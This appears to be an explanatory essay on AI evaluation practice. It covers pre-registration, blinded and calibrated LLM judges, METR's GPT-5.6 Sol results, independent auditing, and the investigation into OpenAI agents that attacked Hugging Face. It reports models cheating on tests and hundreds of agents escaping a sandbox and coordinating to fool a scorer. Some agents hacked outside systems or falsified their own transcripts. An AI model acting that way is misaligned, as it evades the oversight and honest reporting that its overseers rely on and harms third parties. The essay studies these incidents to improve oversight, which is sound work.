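The scoring method mattered even more for the exploratory findings. Gringras compared his LLM judge with a keyword scorer that looks for refusal phrases, a crude method that Souly and colleagues had found to overstate harm. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

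| Exploratory finding | Keyword scorer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in needless refusals under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact agreement in a three-way comparison | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in how DeepSeek handled borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate steps that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Types of safety behaviour across models | Three distinct types | Distinct only for clear-cut requests |

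An earlier version of the paper used the keyword scorer, although the registered plan called for an LLM judge. Readers could see this departure by comparing the paper with the plan, though registration did not prevent it. The current version uses the registered method.

### What went wrong despite registration

The questions that Gringras first registered to measure sycophancy were about facts, such as whether the model used a particular technical mechanism, and had nothing to do with sycophancy. After noticing the mistake, he registered an addendum with new questions, in which a user expresses an opinion and the model has to choose whether to agree. He kept the old questions as a control.

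He also lists nine departures from the plan, four of which he later corrected by following it. The others include adding a sixth model, changing the main statistical method, and limiting some answers to half the planned length because of a configuration error. He had expected to run 1,000 to 2,000 versions of the analysis but ran about 400. For a second registered experiment, he had planned to use fresh questions but reused some from the main study, and he did not run the planned tests. He therefore presents its results as descriptive.

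Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Small decisions about how to phrase a prompt or read an answer could have favored Opus without anyone noticing. When he left Opus out, the drop under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained highly significant, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant. He asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

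A company that reported its tests this openly would give critics plenty to quote. But most of these problems could also occur in an unregistered study, and readers would have no plan to check it against.

### How LLM judges err

Gringras blinded his LLM judge by stripping the answers of the chain of thought, traces of the scaffold and anything that named the model. Only the 19% of answers that came from the test of refusals needed blinding. A simple program scored the rest against an answer key, which required no judgment.

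Earlier researchers have measured several ways LLM judges can go wrong. According to Gringras, Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but that the order of the answers influenced them and that they favoured long answers and answers they had written themselves. Shankar and colleagues found that a judge's standards can drift during scoring.

The study's data contain a possible sign of self-preference. Its main judge was Gemini 3 Flash, and Opus 4.6 rescored a sample that included some of its own answers. Calculated from the published counts, the judges' disagreement rate was 4.6% on the other models' answers and 8.4% on those by Opus. Leniency by Opus towards its own answers could explain the difference, but the counts do not show which judge was more lenient, and Opus may have given more answers that were hard to classify. The main judge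 wasn't neutral either, since Google makes both Gemini 3 Flash and one of the tested models.

Judges also agree less on the questions that matter most in adversarial testing. GPT-5.2 rescored about 50 answers from each of the four tests. Gringras measured its agreement with the original scores using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.93 for social bias and 0.95 for truthfulness, which were originally scored with an answer key, but 0.49 for refusals, which were originally scored by the LLM judge.

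Even close agreement between two judges would not show that they were right, because they could share the same mistakes. Gringras acknowledges that a blinded human check would be stronger evidence. Human graders have found serious errors before, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro marking olympiad solutions too generously.

### Blinding and calibrating a judge

A tester can reduce favouritism by choosing a judge from a company that has no model in the test, or by using several judges and publishing each one's scores. If the judge compares two answers, the tester can show it each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. She can catch drift in the scoring by placing the same few answers at the beginning, middle and end of the queue.

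Calibration means finding out how often the judge is wrong and correcting for it. People who don't know which system produced which answer score a random sample, and the tester compares their labels with the judge's. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 40 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful, the judge will flag 36 of them and 48 harmless ones, a reported rate of 8.4%. The tester can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

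(8.4% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 4%

If the developer then cuts the true rate to 1%, the judge will still flag 5.9% of answers, so a fourfold improvement would look like a drop of less than a third. When harmful answers are rare, most of the answers the judge flags will be harmless, so its false-alarm rate matters more than its ability to catch harmful answers.

The tester has to calibrate the judge separately for each system because the judge's error rates can differ between two systems that fail equally often, as in the example by Chouldechova and colleagues. Subtracting the same correction from both scores would leave the false difference between them in place. Gringras likewise warns against using the average disagreement between judges as a uniform correction.

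Blinding is even more important for the human labelers than for the judge. If the developer's staff know which answers came from the new model and label its borderline cases as harmless, calibrating the judge on those labels will bias every later score in the same direction.

### One scoring rule and three results

A fair and accurate scorer still needs a rule to apply. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that included its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

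| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same attempts by the same model, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. A developer could quote 11.3 hours to calm regulators or 270 hours to impress investors.

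METR already had a standard rule, so its reason for putting the 11.3-hour estimate first did not depend on the result. Registration is largely meant to provide such a reason. But a rule set in advance is not necessarily right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the estimate extremely uncertain. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

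METR published all three, which lets readers see how much the result depended on the rule. The result also depended heavily on which attempts people counted as cheating. Blinding would help here, because people who sort the attempts without knowing which model made them, or how the total is coming out, have less opportunity to be strict or lenient when it is convenient.

### Registering the wrong test

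Gringras's most reliable finding was that map-reduce made models less safe, but it may be weak evidence about safety. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split a question into parts, the copies of the model that worked on the parts usually didn't see the answer options. On a sample of 200 questions, Opus gave 189 safe answers directly and 157 under map-reduce. When Gringras passed the options on to every copy, Opus gave 186. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, and none of it for the fifth. People who use this scaffold would still get worse answers to such questions, but an author who looked only at the registered measure might have concluded that the models' values had weakened.

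A beneficiary can also register a test because she already knows how it will come out. Gringras gave five models the same sycophancy questions in two formats, one with answer options and one without. With options, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57% of the time and Opus 42%. Without them, GPT-5.2 resisted 60% of the time and Opus 75%. The scoring method changed along with the format, so the format may not be the only cause of the difference. Either model's developer could register the format that favours its own model, follow the plan exactly and truthfully report that its model won.

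Because AI tests take little time and money, a developer can find a favourable format before registering the test. It could run 300 prompts on Monday, see that the result is good, and register the same test on Tuesday. A time stamp proves when the developer posted the plan, but not whether the developer already knew the result. One remedy is for an outsider to write new prompts after the registration date and send them to a version of the model that the developer can no longer change.

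### Exploring before the plan exists

Nobody can script every message a skilled red-teamer will send, because she chooses each one after reading the model's last answer. A strict script would also make her much worse at finding new failures.

A developer can still register how many people will test the model and for how long, which harms they will look for, what will count as success, and who will score the logs. It can also promise to report every session. A reader who learns that ten experts found nothing in 400 hours then knows that the developer didn't run 4,000 hours of tests and report only the 400 with the fewest findings.

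To measure a success rate, the team should explore first and then run a registered test. Suppose a red-teamer notices that a certain kind of role-play got harmful answers to 6 of the first 10 requests. The 60% is probably too high, because she would have paid less attention to the role-play if it had started badly. The team can then settle the wording, register a test with 200 new requests, and perhaps find a rate of 35%. It should publish both figures and say which came from exploration. Gringras did something similar after he noticed the pattern in the map-reduce results. He settled the design of a new experiment before collecting its 4,400 answers, but he still labels it exploratory because the main results had suggested it.

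### When the style gives the system away

Removing a model's name doesn't always hide its identity. Gringras also tried three commercial scaffolds. Answers to a set of factual questions averaged 765 characters with one scaffold and a single character with another, so any scorer could have told them apart. Differences between chatbots are usually subtler, but an LLM judge may still give a familiar style higher scores even if it can't name the model.

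A tester can measure how well the blinding worked by asking the scorers to guess where each answer came from. If there were two systems and the scorers guessed right half the time, the blinding worked. If they were right 80% of the time, readers should treat the scores as largely unblinded. Rewriting every answer in a uniform style would hide its source better, but it could also remove the details that make an answer harmful. In some experiments the condition is impossible to hide, as when a judge in an AI debate can see that there are two debaters.

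Neither pre-registration nor blinded scoring catches ordinary software mistakes. In the test with the 765-character answers, the scoring program looked for a standalone capital letter and sometimes mistook the "I" in a sentence such as "I can determine that..." for the model's choice. This created a 48-point gap between two of the scaffolds, which fell to 15 points when Gringras fixed the error. In another test, a program had left out the answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown" and the scaffolds seemed to make every model more biased. Both errors looked like interesting discoveries. His specification curve had not detected the first one, and he found both by reading the prompts and the models' answers.

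## Does bringing in outside testers remove the bias?

Gringras would still like an independent team to repeat his study. AI developers can also bring in outsiders, though often not to repeat a test. A team that repeats a test gets its own result, as the researchers who re-tested published defences did. A team that reviews the developer's evidence reads about tests the developer ran and suggests improvements. After an incident, investigators reconstruct what happened from records, most of which may belong to the company they are investigating.

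An outside tester who repeats a test gives readers a second measurement, but can't tell them how many runs the developer left out. An outsider might find those runs in the developer's records, if the developer allows the search. In both cases, the outsider may depend on the developer for money, access or permission to publish.

### Auditors paid by the factory

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factory chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. For most factories that was less than the cost of taking the required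 measurements, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. The study covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit, and they randomly assigned about half to the new system (233, according to 3ie, one of the study's funders).

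| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Chance |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of measuring |
| Repeat measurements | Little oversight | A 20% chance of an unannounced repeat by another agency |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

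The researchers checked for false reports in both groups by having technical agencies measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the limit, which would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement still appeared when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two. The new system therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories.

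The experiment introduced all the changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. A central pool might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. The researchers also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

An AI evaluator also has more ways to please a client without writing anything false, such as agreeing to a narrower question or describing a bad result more gently. METR takes no fee, which removes one of the conflicts that existed in Gujarat, but a developer can still decide whether to invite METR and what to let it see.

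### Reviewing OpenAI's evidence

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested whether someone could retrain the model to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

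The review improved the tests. For example, METR asked for extra checks on a biology test that seemed likely to decide the model's risk rating. OpenAI fixed problems that had made the test's scores too high, then ran every model again. In this case, the correction made the models look less dangerous.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table shows eight. The difference may come from a recommendation to set clear criteria for rating a model as high-risk, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept to them.

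OpenAI also had the right to review and approve what METR published. When discussing the missing criteria, METR originally mentioned differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the final version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it treats drafts as confidential. METR did so and told readers about the cut, so they know the versions differed but not how.

METR's earlier report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of them affected the conclusions.

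These disclosures matter because a right to make secret cuts would weaken even a favourable report. Suppose an outside tester reports a serious problem in 80% of models that have one and 5% of models that don't. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises a reader's belief that the model is safe from 50% to 83%.

If the developer secretly removes the problem from the report half the time, readers will see a clean report for 97.5% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. The ratio between these rates falls to about 1.6, so a clean report should raise belief that the model is safe only to 62%. If the tester always tells readers when the developer has removed something important, the ratio for a clean report without such a warning returns to 4.75. But that relies on the tester's judgment of what is important and her willingness to annoy the developer.

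### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of problems about exploiting weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, which can take many actions on a computer without a person approving each one. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but some agents got out and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

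On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked them to carry out, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The terms below come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

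| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| People and time | Three investigators, six days at OpenAI over three visits |
| Dates covered | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI |
| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with its researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Quotations | At most 30 direct extracts from the agents' chains of thought |
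| Money | No fee, but about $400,000 in free credits to use OpenAI's models |

The choice of questions was less one-sided than the choice of dates. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the other, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The limit on quotations also had less effect than it might have, because the investigators could paraphrase further extracts and marked where they did. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100 extracts.

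The terms barred the investigators from examining several subjects on which OpenAI might look bad: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, how well the company had responded, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI wrote in its own report that a monitoring tool had picked up suspicious activity on June 27, almost two weeks before the attack began. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using internal software as an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. This account is probably true, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing detail. But METR and Redwood had no mandate to look for other missed warnings.

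OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its main findings. CrowdStrike worked with OpenAI's lawyers, which made its role less independent than METR's.

METR did not check OpenAI's account, though readers might assume it had because the two reports came out together. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the terms of METR's investigation. OpenAI read several drafts of METR's report and used the investigation in its own, so where the two reports agree, they are not fully independent evidence.

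### From 30% of the record to more than 90%

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of what individual agents had done, then about 200 more. Its staff had found them by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators also got a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

On their second visit they used the message board to test how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

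For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts it had selected with a simpler, broader search. Some were duplicates, and the total came to about 1,300. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board by the end.

Much like the FDA's list of drug trials, the message board let outsiders measure what was missing. Without it, they would have had to take OpenAI's word that the first 280 or so transcripts were representative. OpenAI's selection need not have been dishonest, because a search for obvious signs of a break-in will tend to miss agents that helped in less obvious ways.

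The extra data changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned for the first time that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators could also now see who had written and read each message, which let them reconstruct how the agents had organised the work.

METR had asked for broader data after the first visit, but offered to publish without it if the report could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI initially accepted that offer because assembling the data would take much longer. It supplied the fuller set after the checks had shown how much was missing. The prospect of a report saying that the investigators had seen a minority of the evidence may have helped persuade OpenAI, though it may simply have needed the time.

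### How the two accounts differ

OpenAI first said publicly that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, as The Decoder reported at the time. OpenAI's August report gives much the same motive. METR and Redwood concluded that most of the agents had a different goal.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server workers and downloaded four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
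| Main motive | To find solutions to the test | To learn how the automated scorer worked, so as to fool it |
| Falsified records | No observed attempt affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained falsified actions, all of them small tests |

Both descriptions of scale can be true. OpenAI counted what the agents reached, but its chapter on the break-in does not give the number of agents. A reader of that chapter could picture a handful, while METR reported hundreds of agents working together.

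METR and Redwood have a strong argument about motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it, so they had little need to steal answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer in an unintended way. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.

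The numbers behind this are less firm. The investigators had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. When it could give an agent more than one aim, it classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records. METR says that the two aims were often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's version therefore seems to have some basis but to be incomplete.

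It is also the more comfortable version for OpenAI, because looking up answers is a familiar form of cheating and a plan by hundreds of agents to deceive a scorer sounds worse. Still, OpenAI's report does describe agents that tried to erase or alter their records so that the scorer would not notice the cheating.

The statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. The two reports may refer to different logs, but METR understood its transcripts to be the kind a real scorer would have used. If METR had been able to read OpenAI's draft, it could have asked about the discrepancy before publication.

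Hugging Face had published its own account on July 29, which Forlini describes as more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from its own systems. As the victim, Hugging Face had its own interests, including not having its security look careless. But it held records that OpenAI had not selected. METR could compare its finding about when the agents lost access with the date Hugging Face gave, and the two matched.

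Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR and Redwood summarised the instructions, which told agents to use only a specified weakness and that they would fail if they did anything else. The summary helps, but readers can't check whether the prompt's wording encouraged the agents to go further.

### The analysts were AI models too

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, although about 95% of the participating agents were copies of the other, an internal research model. The investigators could not run that model themselves, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too.

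METR acknowledges that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and that another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the plan.

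These errors need not all favour OpenAI. METR worries that Sol's summaries made the agents look too innocent, but also exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. METR noticed no case of Sol misleading it on purpose, but could not rule this out.

The investigators checked what they could by hand, and they argue that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time without AI. Figures from simple searches or counts, such as the number of messages, are more dependable than those that needed Sol to judge an agent's reasons. As a partial remedy, another company's model could analyse a random sample of the same transcripts. OpenAI might object to showing its confidential data to a competitor's model, but it could run an open model on its own computers.

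### Was it independent?

Critics argue that a report is not independent if the company under investigation chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could remove passages. They also point out that OpenAI could decline to invite the same people next time. Some would prefer something closer to an air-accident inquiry, in which investigators have legal powers and control their own report. Others think METR should have refused to take part once it learned that the earlier incidents were out of scope.

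In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It admits that these concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but it stands by its conclusions on the questions it was asked to answer.

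METR says in its defence that OpenAI was forthcoming, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the investigators back twice when their data turned out to be incomplete. The report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". It had an interest in that judgment because, as The Decoder reported, it had urged companies in July to let independent researchers investigate such incidents.

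The footnote is a good reason to read METR's praise of OpenAI with some caution. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the findings OpenAI would not have liked, such as the 700 agents and the attempt to fool the scorer, because any bias from the relationship would probably have pushed METR towards leaving those out or playing them down.

If METR had refused, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI and Hugging Face. But OpenAI can now say that independent experts investigated the incident, and many people who hear this will not know which questions the experts could not examine. The report is good evidence about what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but almost no evidence about how well OpenAI supervised them.

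Commentators have interests too. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* discloses at the start that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators and committed his company to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic gave a METR team this kind of access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November.

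Unlike other outsiders, embedded evaluators who are present while the developer runs its tests can see the four failed runs as well as the one that ends up in the system card. They could also compare a registered plan with what the staff did. In the Hugging Face case, an evaluator already inside OpenAI in June might have learned of the first warning at the time, instead of arriving more than two weeks after the attack with no mandate to examine it.

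But the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, has objected that access is not evidence. Readers learn nothing about a model from the fact that a trustworthy evaluator works inside the company that made it. They need to know what the evaluator examined and found, and whether the developer removed any of it. An evaluator who sees everything but can publish only what the developer approves may even make things worse, if people take her presence as an endorsement.

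METR and Redwood had to ask repeatedly for more records and needed a way to measure what was missing, which also suggests that access is rarely complete at first. A permanent evaluator would have more time for this, but also more time to befriend the staff, which Charnock and colleagues list among the risks. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, although each new one would have to learn how the company works. Rotation was not enough in Gujarat, where auditors had to change factories after three years.

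| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old audits in Gujarat | The factory | The factory | The auditor, who needs the factory's business |
| New audits in Gujarat | Chance | A central pool | The auditor, who may face a repeat measurement |
| METR's review of the gpt-oss tests | OpenAI | METR's policy is to take no fee | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
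| METR and Redwood's investigation | OpenAI | No fee, but free credits from OpenAI | METR and Redwood, with redactions by OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | METR takes no fee | Depends on the agreement |
| Uninvited re-tests | The testers | Their employers or funders | The testers |

### Paying and protecting outsiders

Under an AI version of the Gujarat system, developers would pay into a common fund. An outside body would choose an evaluator at random from an approved list, and a second team would repeat perhaps one test in five without warning. At first, there may be too few qualified evaluators for random choice to make much difference, and some may already work with the developer being tested.

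An outside evaluator with her own budget would still depend on the developer's cooperation. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days, which a fund could have paid for. But they also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million and to switch off filters that were blocking their analysis, and only the developer can do these things.

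Uninvited researchers have the most freedom to publish, but a developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue them. A legal safe harbour would protect them if they followed certain rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first and leaving other people's data alone. The developer would not choose them, pay them or edit their work. The developer would still need a way to tell honest researchers from attackers, and the rules should not let it base that judgment on whether it likes the findings.

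Even with full legal protection, uninvited researchers can test only what they can access. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so no outsider could have tested it beforehand without an invitation.

Governments can require or encourage developers to bring in outsiders. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that calls for companies to have an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could replace the auditor or stop having audits.

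Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This prevents developers from skipping the audit in years when they expect a bad result. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and factories that failed to submit one could lose their water and electricity. The factories submitted their audits, but 29% of the readings that Duflo and colleagues checked under the old system were falsely reported as within the limit.
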